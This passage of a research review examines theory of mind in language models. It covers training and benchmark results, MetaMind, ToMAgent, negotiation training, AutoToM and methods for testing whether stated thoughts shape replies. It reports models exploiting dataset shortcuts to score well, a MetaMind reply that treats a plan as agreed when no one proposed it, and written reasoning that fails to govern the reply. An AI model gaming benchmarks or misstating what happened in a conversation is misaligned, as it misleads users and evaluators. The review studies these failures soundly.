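| | Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | ToMATO 56.8%, ExploreToM 63.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | ToMATO 70.4%, ExploreToM 71.0% |

Training on ExploreToM raised the score on that dataset by more than 30 points with every method, but lowered the score on Hi-ToM by more than 8 points. Training on OpenToM using reinforcement learning with reasoning improved accuracy on both new datasets. The reward was of the same kind in both cases, so what the model learned depended heavily on the data. This is the best evidence for the objection to Zhang and colleagues' argument, because the same objective produced transferable skills with only one of the two training datasets.

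Hi-ToM and ExploreToM both have shortcuts of their own, which weakens the comparison. A model might lose points on Hi-ToM by applying the wrong shortcut, or gain points on ExploreToM by finding a useful one. ToMATO had no detected shortcut, and the gain there was only 2.9 points.

Other tests on sound data make it more likely that the improvement is real. Some models were trained only on questions about what one person thinks, then tested on questions about what one person thinks another thinks. On OpenToM, accuracy on the harder questions was 45.7% without training, 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.3% after reinforcement learning with reasoning. On MMToM, the researchers moved the stories from an apartment to five unfamiliar settings, such as ancient Egypt and outer space. The move lowered accuracy by an average of 7.3 points for models trained with supervised fine-tuning and 2.4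 points for those trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers also repeated Ullman's kind of test on a larger scale. They used GPT-5 to make small changes to stories that reversed the answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 83.1% on the original stories and 66.0% on the changed ones. The model trained using reinforcement learning with reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%.

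Two averages can hide which stories the model got right in both versions. If a is the accuracy on the originals and b the accuracy on the rewrites, at least a + b − 1 of the pairs must have two correct answers. Dividing by a gives the smallest possible share of correct originals for which the model also got the rewrite right:

(a + b − 1) / a

The model trained with reinforcement learning followed at least 79% of the changes where it had answered the original correctly, calculated as (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891. The corresponding minimum for supervised fine-tuning is 59%.

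Reasoning seems to have helped a good deal. Without it, reinforcement learning reached 78.7% on OpenToM, about 10 points lower than with it. An untrained model's accuracy also rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when it read the trained model's reasoning with the final answer removed. But the study did not compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked examples, which might close some of the gap. It also used only question-and-answer tests with beliefs nested no more than two deep, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some shortcuts.

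Their results cast doubt on an earlier, more pessimistic finding. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning with reasoning to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested it on OpenToM. The untrained model scored 59.2% when asked to reason, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. A version trained on FANToM's yes-or-no questions got 91.5% of them right, but did no better than the untrained model at listing who knew something in the same conversations.

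Its accuracy on Hi-ToM shows what it had learned instead.

| Training on Hi-ToM | One person's belief | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| One to three levels | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Four levels only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The model trained on one to three levels did best on four-level questions, which it had never seen, even though people and untrained models generally find deeper nesting harder. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting patterns in the dataset. One likely pattern is Zhong and colleagues' rule, which works best on the deepest questions.

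All three training datasets are among the four that Zhong and colleagues later flagged. The earlier study is good evidence that training on those three does not teach a general skill, but it doesn't show that a small model can't learn one. The gains from training on OpenToM suggest that a small model can learn at least part of such a skill.

### Evidence that models do represent what others think

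Some apparent failures of inference have other causes. Strachan and colleagues (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker gives offence through ignorance. For example, a guest might call the curtains horrible just after the host has bought them. Asked whether the guest knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the guest knew or didn't know, GPT-4 usually chose the right answer, so it could draw the conclusion but had avoided committing to it.

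In the same study, LLaMA2-70B beat people on the original faux pas stories, but it may have done so without the kind of inference that the other model made despite failing. Further tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied.

Researchers have also looked inside models for representations of other people's beliefs. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Jamali and colleagues (2023), which used stories designed for single-neuron recordings in people and found that the models' internal representations carried information about whether a belief was true or false. This is evidence that the models process more than surface wording. But as with the probes Sturgeon and colleagues used on Darwin's beliefs, finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it to choose an answer. To test that, researchers would have to alter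 the representation and see whether the model's prediction of the character's behaviour changes to match.

Outsiders cannot examine the mechanism behind a model's behaviour when a company keeps the model's parameters private. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5 agents formed accurate beliefs about opponents at every level of nesting it tested, but it notes that the mechanism cannot be explained in closed models.

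In late 2026, models still made many errors on questions about beliefs about beliefs, and their scores depended heavily on how they were prompted. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models on 1,800 such questions. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1%. A method called HOPTRACE raised these scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. The main runs did not use extended thinking, so these figures do not show the models' best possible performance.

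The evidence supports the claim that models often fail to use what they can infer about a person unless the question or the training data makes it necessary. It counts against the broader claim that these methods produce only surface matching. Someone building an assistant for tenants has to find out how often their own model fails this way in the kinds of conversations it will have.

### Running the tests

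A useful starting point is a short story with a changed version that reverses the answers. For example:

> Water is coming through Dana's kitchen ceiling. Mr Hale, who is on holiday in Spain, texts her a photo of the beach.

In the changed version, Dana rang Mr Hale about the leak an hour earlier. The tester asks whether Mr Hale is likely to know about the leak, whether his next message will be about the plumber or the weather, and whether it was reasonable to send the photo. The story leaves out words such as "knows" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that his knowledge matters. Each question needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer could act as a reminder. A few people should answer the questions first, and the tester should drop any story they disagree on.

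With 20 such pairs, the tester should count the pairs in which the model got both versions right. A model that always answers that Mr Hale doesn't know will get half of the answers right but no complete pairs. A model that guesses will get about 5 pairs right, and has about a 1.4% chance of getting 10 or more.

Before trusting the result, the tester should write a few simple rules, such as "choose the answer that mentions the most recent event", and score them on the same stories. If a rule does well, the test set needs more stories in which that rule gives the wrong answer.

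| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about awareness in both versions | The model gives the same answer to both | It is following the usual form of the story, or has missed the changed detail |
| State outright that Mr Hale heard about the leak | Its answers become correct | It had trouble working out what he would learn from the call |
| Ask about his next message and whether the photo was reasonable | It gets awareness right and these wrong | It can identify what he knows but doesn't apply it |
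| Repeat those questions with its answer about awareness in the prompt | Its answers become correct | A step that makes the model state the other person's knowledge may help |
| Ask which answer is more likely | It stops saying that the story doesn't tell | It was being cautious |
| Move the story to a school where the heating has failed while the head teacher is away | It gets the rental stories right and the school ones wrong | What it learned is tied to familiar settings |
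| Ask how likely he is to send the photo if he knows and if he doesn't, then ask what the photo suggests he knows | The answers contradict each other | It has no single account linking his knowledge to his actions |

Passing all of these tests is some reason to trust a model in similar situations, whatever computation it uses. Someone with access to the model's parameters can also test whether changing its internal representation of Mr Hale's knowledge changes the message it predicts he will send.

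## Making the model state what the other person thinks before it answers

In the story about Mary and the mouldy chips, models that correctly inferred she was unaware of the mould often failed to use this when judging her, but did better after a reminder. Ordinary conversations don't include such reminders, so several research groups have made the model write its own by stating what the other person probably thinks or wants before it replies.

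### How MetaMind works

Zhang and colleagues built MetaMind to fix the faults they see in role-play prompting and preference training. It works in three stages, each run by an "agent", which is a set of prompts to a language model whose parameters stay the same.

In the first stage, the model reads the latest message, the conversation so far and a "social memory" of the user's preferences and emotional patterns. It writes several guesses about the user's state of mind and labels each one as a belief, desire, intention, emotion or thought. If the user says work has been exhausting lately, the guesses might include burnout, frustration and a wish for sympathy.

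In the second stage, the model revises each guess to fit cultural norms, ethical rules and people's roles. If it guessed that a remark to a colleague was flirtatious, it may reinterpret the remark as professional admiration. This can prevent an embarrassing reply, though it can also replace a correct guess with a wrong but more respectable one.

MetaMind then picks the revised guess with the highest score:

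score = λ × P(guess | context) + (1 − λ) × ln [P(guess | context) / P(guess)]

The context is the message, the conversation and the memory, and P(guess) is the probability the model gives the guess without any of them. The first term favours likely guesses, while the second favours guesses that the context has made more likely. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

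Suppose a tenant writes that she can't stop thinking about the rent increase. One guess is that she is worried about money, with a probability of 0.6 in context and 0.5 beforehand. Another is that she is afraid of losing the flat where her mother lived, with a probability of 0.3 in context and 0.05 beforehand. With λ at 0.5, the scores are

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) ≈ 0.39

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) ≈ 1.05

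The second guess scores higher, although it is only half as likely to be right. Bayes' rule would favour the first, because the probability in context already takes the prior into account. MetaMind raises the scores of specific guesses, presumably because "she is worried about money" fits almost any tenant and does little to guide the reply. With the λ of 0.6 that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, the second guess still scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.43. The first would score higher only if λ exceeded 0.84.

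In practice the first term may hardly matter. MetaMind calculates the probability of a guess by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. A guess of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about one in a million, so the choice between guesses depends almost entirely on the second term. If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, MetaMind prompts it to rate each guess as high, mid or low and converts the rating to a number, such as 0.9 for high. This keeps the first term large enough to matter, but guesses can easily tie because there are only three ratings.

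In the third stage, the model writes a reply based on the winning guess and scores its own draft:

utility = β × empathy + (1 − β) × coherence

In the experiments, β is 0.8. A draft that scores 0.95 for empathy and 0.6 for coherence gets 0.88 overall. This is below the pass mark of 0.9, so the model tries again, up to three times.

Whether the reply fits the chosen guess determines half of the coherence score, but only a tenth of the total score. The empathy score gives credit for phrases such as "I understand", so the system partly rewards surface patterns even though it was designed to go beyond them.

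### What MetaMind achieved

| Test | Model | Alone | With MetaMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench, multiple-choice questions about mental states | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| ToMBench | o3 | 90.3% | 92.2% |
| Social tasks in a simulated town | GPT-4 | 39.4% | 73.9% |
| SOTOPIA goal score, out of 10 | GPT-4 | 7.62 | 8.71 |

Without help, o3 already scored higher on ToMBench than people, who score 86.1%, so it had little room to improve. The gains for some other models are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 70.7% to 81.0%, and another shows it rising from 66.7% to 70.7%.

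The ToMBench gain for GPT-4 may also be too high, because the researchers chose MetaMind's settings on ToMBench. They tried 112,211 combinations of λ, β and the number of guesses. The best combination used six guesses and got 82.2% of the questions right. The best scores with five and seven guesses were 75.6% and 75.5%, barely better than GPT-4 alone. It is hard to see why a seventh guess would lower the score so much, so the researchers may partly have fitted the settings to the questions.

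The result on simulated tasks is more impressive and doesn't depend on an LLM judge. Characters had to make appointments, invite companions or ask for help, and were scored on outcomes such as the number of guests who turned up. But there were only 30 episodes, five of each kind. MetaMind raised GPT-4's score from 1.2% to 65.0% on appointments and from 2.3% to 67.1% on invitations, and these two tasks accounted for more than three fifths of the overall gain. The test's creators had already raised GPT-4's average to 54.4% with another prompting method.

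Human evaluators also ranked replies to 120 social situations without knowing which system wrote them. They put MetaMind first 67.5% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5. However, they judged the replies on clarity, depth and scientific rigour, and a clear, deep reply can still be based on a misreading of the person.

### Do the results support the diagnosis?

If models do badly in social situations mainly because they don't infer mental states, removing the stage that infers them should lower MetaMind's performance most. The researchers removed each part in turn.

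| Part removed | Simulated tasks | Social-cognition questions from ToMBench | SOTOPIA goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 80.5 | 8.71 |
| Mental-state inference | 68.3 (−5.6) | 77.9 (−2.6) | 7.80 (−0.91) |
| Revision by social norms | 70.5 (−3.4) | 76.7 (−3.8) | 8.43 (−0.28) |
| Final check | 57.8 (−16.1) | 79.1 (−1.4) | 8.05 (−0.66) |
| Social memory | 63.9 (−10.0) | 75.4 (−5.1) | 8.55 (−0.16) |

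On the simulated tasks, MetaMind without mental-state inference still scored almost 29 points more than GPT-4 alone. Removing the final check or the memory lowered scores much more, and both might help with any multi-step task, social or not. In SOTOPIA, where each speaker has a private goal, removing the inference stage erased 0.91 of the 1.09 points that MetaMind had gained. The diagnosis therefore fits SOTOPIA much better than the simulated tasks. A useful further control would have had GPT-4 write and check the same number of drafts without any mention of mental states.

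MetaMind is a prompting method, and one of its prompts tells the model to act as an expert in social context. It runs on preference-tuned models such as GPT-4 and o3. Its gains, like the effect of the reminders about Mary, therefore suggest that these models already had some of the ability.

Showing that preference training causes the problem would require comparing a model before and after that training, using the same prompts, and neither the main paper nor its appendix does this. The 16 models in the full results differ in size, developer and many aspects of training, and the experiments change only the prompting for each one. The paper does compare MetaMind with an adapted version of Generative Agents, the system with a memory stream and reflections. That version raised GPT-4's score on ToMBench only slightly, from 74.8% to 75.1%, but raised its score on the simulated tasks to 53.3%.

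### When a wrong guess enters the memory

A conversation in the appendix about renewing a lease shows how an extra stage can add errors. Alex asks a flatmate, Jamie, whether they should sign for another year. MetaMind, playing Jamie, drafts a sensible reply but invents details about dirty dishes and noise. The check rejects the draft, so Alex never sees it. But the social memory now records that Alex appreciates open dialogue about their shared home, although no such dialogue has taken place.

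The second draft proposes a chore schedule and quiet hours. The third begins, "That sounds like a great plan," as if these were already agreed. Alex receives the third draft, despite having proposed no plan. It scored 0.93, while the first draft, which was better, scored 0.86. A developer could avoid this error by storing only messages that were sent and keeping the model's guesses separate from what the user said.

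In another case, MetaMind plays one of two analysts competing for a promotion. It correctly infers that its rival wants to shake its confidence before a presentation, and it answers with an insult that ends, "Better polish your excuses." This reply also scores 0.93, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure because someone who wants to lead a team would do better to stay calm. MetaMind used its inference to win the argument, although the goal was to get the promotion.

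### Training the model to state useful thoughts

In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained models to write down mental states and then use them. Their method, ToMAgent, tries different thoughts and keeps those that lead to good conversations.

Suppose Dana is a few messages into her negotiation with Mr Hale. Training on this conversation would go as follows:

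1. The model playing Dana writes two short paragraphs about her own state of mind and his. One might say that he is worried about finding a new tenant, the other that he has forgotten about the burst pipe.
2. For each paragraph it writes two possible next messages, which gives four candidates.
3. A second model plays Mr Hale, and each of the four conversations continues for up to four more turns.
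4. An LLM judge scores from 0 to 10 how far each side has reached its goal, and the method averages the two scores.
5. Every paragraph and message with an average of at least 9 goes into the training data. If none reaches 9, only the best pair does.
6. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the chosen paragraph from the conversation, and the chosen message from the conversation and the paragraph.

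Because step 4 averages the two sides' scores, a message that gets Dana a 10 and Mr Hale a 6 ranks below one that gets them both a 9. The training data came from 500 SOTOPIA-π episodes, each cut off after at most four turns so that nobody had reached their goal yet.

Hwang and colleagues compared several versions of the method on SOTOPIA's hard tasks. The table shows goal scores out of 10, averaged over the two speakers, both copies of the same model.

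| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, prompted to state mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies alone | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states alone | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Prompting the 7B model to write out mental states helped it more than training it on successful replies. Training it on mental states alone achieved almost all the gain from training on both mental states and replies, but adding the replies clearly helped the other two models. The prompt helped less on the full set of scenarios, raising the 7B model's score only from 7.26 to 7.30, perhaps because ordinary scenarios leave less to work out.

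Stating mental states also improved relationships. On the hard tasks, the 7B model's relationship score, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from 0.58 to 2.17 with the prompt and to 2.33 with the full training. Training on replies alone raised it only to 1.36.

GPT-5-mini assigned these scores. When three other judges were included, the 7B model's average goal score was 6.05 after training on mental states alone and 6.00 after training on both mental states and replies, so adding the replies no longer helped. The full method still scored higher than the untrained model with every judge. Human evaluators checked GPT-5-mini's explanations for 25 conversations and found that 84% of the explanations about goals were valid, but they did not score the conversations.

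An average of both sides' scores can be misleading when an agent represents only one side. Hwang and colleagues also had the trained 7B model talk to untrained partners of four sizes. Its own goal score was between 4.14 and 4.39, while the average of the two sides was between 5.23 and 5.86, so the partner always did better. The partner also always did better when the model had only the prompt. Stating the other side's wishes may make an agent more considerate without helping it get what its own side wants.

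The method selects mental states that lead to high scores, without checking whether they are true. If Dana's model writes that Mr Hale is lonely, and the friendly message that follows leads to a deal, the guess becomes a training example even if he only wanted to settle the matter quickly. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for useful states of mind, not a single correct one. But SOTOPIA records each character's private goal, so a researcher could check how often the model's guesses match it.

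### Small negotiators that predict the next move

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026) tested the same idea in games where the deal itself determines the score. Wenyue Hua, Zachary Huang, Tyler Payne, Safoora Yousefi, Saleema Amershi and Asli Celikyilmaz, all at Microsoft Research, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to negotiate on someone's behalf. They call their method SocialRL, but it is unrelated to the SocialRL of Jianing Wang and colleagues, which scores messages on six dimensions.

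In one of their price games, the buyer's score is

(buyer's limit − agreed price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If Dana would pay up to £960 and Mr Hale would accept £930, a rent of £940 gives her £20 of the £30 between their limits, or 0.67. Long and considerate messages don't increase her share unless they get her a better price.

Before training, the model had habits that would suit an assistant but not a negotiator. In one game, 62% of its opening messages revealed the most it could pay or mentioned its budget. In another, buyers mentioned their private target price in 52.7% of their messages. Hua and colleagues attribute these habits to training that rewards transparency and agreeableness. This is plausible, but they did not test a model without that training.

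Most of their work uses reinforcement learning on the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. A separate experiment adds theory of mind. At each turn, the model infers what the other side wants, makes its move and then predicts the response. The researchers first prompted the model to do this. They then fine-tuned it on negotiations by GPT-5.2, using either the moves alone or the moves with the inferences and predictions.

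| Game | Untrained | Prompted to infer and predict | Trained on moves | Trained on moves and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Haggling over a second-hand item | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Agreeing the terms of a job | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

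The prompt made the untrained model worse in every game, but training on the thoughts helped in every game. Haggling accounted for well over half of the average advantage that training on the thoughts had over training on moves alone. Reinforcement learning on the value of the deal did better still. Its specialist models averaged about 0.58 on the same four games, though that figure comes from a separate set of evaluations.

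Prompting hurt this model, although a similar prompt helped the models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in Hwang and colleagues' study. Differences in the prompts and scoring may explain this. Hwang and colleagues asked for a short paragraph in ordinary prose, while Hua and colleagues asked for separate inferences and predictions, which may be harder for a small model. The scores also measure different things. A model that infers the other side's wishes and then concedes might raise the average of two goal scores, but it will lose a game that counts only its own share.

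Before training, the model inferred what the other side wanted with 62% accuracy and predicted the other side's next move with about 54%. Training raised accuracy on moves by roughly 30 points and accuracy on preferences to between 63% and 71%. Trained models that predicted moves better also got better deals, while accuracy on preferences had little to do with the results. This is only a correlation, and general improvement could have raised both move prediction and deal quality. If the model writes its prediction after its move, the prediction cannot change that move, but learning to make such predictions may still have taught the model which moves work.

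*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) helps to explain the result by distinguishing two abilities. The first is predicting what someone will do from cues about their mental state. The second is planning how to change that state and so change what the person does. Knowing that Mr Hale dislikes empty flats is enough for the first, but to negotiate, Dana also needs to foresee whether mentioning another flat will make him lower the rent or tell her to take the other flat.

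### Calculating the other person's beliefs

In the methods described so far, the model simply writes a guess about what the other person thinks. AutoToM, by Zhining Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), instead calculates the person's likely beliefs and goals using inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum applied to dots in mazes. In earlier systems of this kind, a researcher had to decide in advance which beliefs and goals mattered. AutoToM has a language model propose them for each question.

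The language model first extracts the facts from the story, such as who did what and when. It then proposes a small network of variables, such as a person's observations, beliefs, goal and action, with a few possible values for each. It estimates each probability, such as how likely the person would be to take a particular action given a particular belief and goal. The estimates are then combined by ordinary arithmetic using Bayes' rule.

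AutoToM then decides whether the network is good enough by calculating

utility = −H(answer) − α × number of mental variables

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is, and α is a small penalty for complexity. AutoToM adds a variable if that raises the utility. If the utility is still too low, it also takes earlier events into account.

In the story where water is coming through Dana's ceiling, Mr Hale texts her a photo of the beach. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he knows about the leak, before the photo is taken into account. Assuming he is a conscientious landlord, the language model estimates that he would send the photo with probability 0.05 if he knew and 0.30 if he didn't. The chance that he knows is then 0.05/0.35, or 14%.

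A further variable could represent his attitude to repairs, with a 50% chance that he avoids them and would send the photo with probability 0.30 whether or not he knows. The probability that he sends the photo if he knows then rises to 0.175, and the chance that he knows becomes 0.175/0.475, or 37%. This second answer accounts for more possibilities but is less certain, so its utility is lower and AutoToM would keep the first. Choosing the more certain answer works well only when the estimates behind it are sound.

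AutoToM's main advantage is that a reader can see where an answer came from. Someone who disagrees with the 14% can find the estimate of 0.05 and question it, which is harder with a paragraph of prose. Zhining Zhang and colleagues report that it scored best on several theory-of-mind tests, but these used questions with known answers. The method infers what a person thinks but does not choose the reply.

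A prompt can include some of this structure without the arithmetic. *UserHarness* (2026) has the model keep a record of what each person has seen, believes and wants, under fixed rules. People update a belief when they see a change and otherwise keep the old one, and they act on what they believe whether or not it is true. These rules are meant to prevent the mistake that GPT-4o made about the neighbour and the hidden snake.

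### When the extra step is worth it

Once trained, ToMAgent takes little extra computation to run. It made one extra call to the model and added about 4.5 seconds per turn on the researchers' hardware, and it used an average of only 47 more tokens per conversation than the untrained model. If the extra step improves one reply in 20, users wait 90 seconds for each improvement. That wait is worthwhile in a negotiation over £20 a month, or £240 a year, but not for a simple request such as looking up a postcode.

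MetaMind needs many more model calls. It writes, revises and scores six guesses, which takes roughly two dozen calls for the first draft if each prompt runs separately. On ToMBench, that is about 390 calls for each extra question GPT-4 gets right, and about 1,260 for o3. Since o3 alone scored 90.3% and GPT-4 with MetaMind scored 81.0%, switching to a stronger model may raise scores more than adding stages to a weaker one.

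The step is most likely to help when a message has several plausible meanings that call for different replies, and when the model answers better after being reminded what the person knows. A developer can test for the second condition with the paired stories about Mr Hale's holiday. The assistant can save time by running the step only on messages it finds ambiguous.

When only the tenant knows whether she wants sympathy or a plan, the assistant should still ask her. A system that has to pick one guess may even make matters worse by replying as if that guess were certain.

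For the housing researcher, the step could make simulated tenants less realistic. Real tenants often misjudge what their landlord wants, and a model that considers his point of view before every message may be too perceptive. If the researcher uses the step, the thoughts should be the character's own, including any mistakes. Dana might believe that Mr Hale has forgotten the burst pipe when he remembers it. None of these studies tested whether stating thoughts makes simulated people behave more like real ones.

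### Checking that the stated thoughts affect the reply

A model may write a perceptive thought and then reply as it would have done anyway, as in one of Hwang and colleagues' examples. Sophia wants a fair price for the rights to her play, and Miles, who owns a production company, has a limited budget. With the untrained model, they haggle between $40,000 and $50,000 without agreeing. With the trained model, they agree on some community showings without mentioning a price. Before her last line, Sophia's stated thoughts include her aim of securing a fair price for the rights, but she then tells Miles that she is excited about the showings.

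Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured how far written reasoning controls what a model does. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid drawn in text to fetch a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction, which showed that its choice typically settled about halfway through. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, the choice had almost always settled before then, typically 523 tokens earlier.

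Much of the later reasoning therefore made no difference to the choice, but the reasoning as a whole did affect it. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a passage from a different decision and forced the model to choose, its action followed the new passage. The grid contained no other people, so the result may not hold in conversation, but the same method can be used there.

To use this test on an assistant, a tester needs to generate the thought and the reply in separate calls, as is possible in ToMAgent. Suppose the assistant's thought about a tenant is "She wants sympathy more than advice." The tester changes the thought to "She wants to know what to do by Friday", keeps the conversation the same and generates the reply again. A reader who hasn't seen the thoughts then decides whether each reply mainly offers sympathy or advice.

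Replies vary from run to run, so the tester also needs a version in which the original thought is only reworded. Suppose that in 40 conversations the type of reply changes 28 times with the opposite thought and 6 times with the reworded one. The content of the thought then makes a difference in roughly 22 of the 40, or 55%. If the two counts are about the same, the content of the thought is not affecting the type of reply.

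A third version uses a thought from an unrelated conversation. If people rate those replies as highly as the originals, the benefit came from something other than understanding this tenant, such as a generally warmer tone.

The tester should check separately whether the model's stated thoughts about the other person are true. The tester can compare them with the other character's written goal in a simulation, or ask some real users afterwards what they wanted. The more closely a model follows its stated thoughts, the more harm a wrong one can do. For example, an assistant that wrongly decides a tenant only wants sympathy, and acts on that, may let her miss a Friday deadline.
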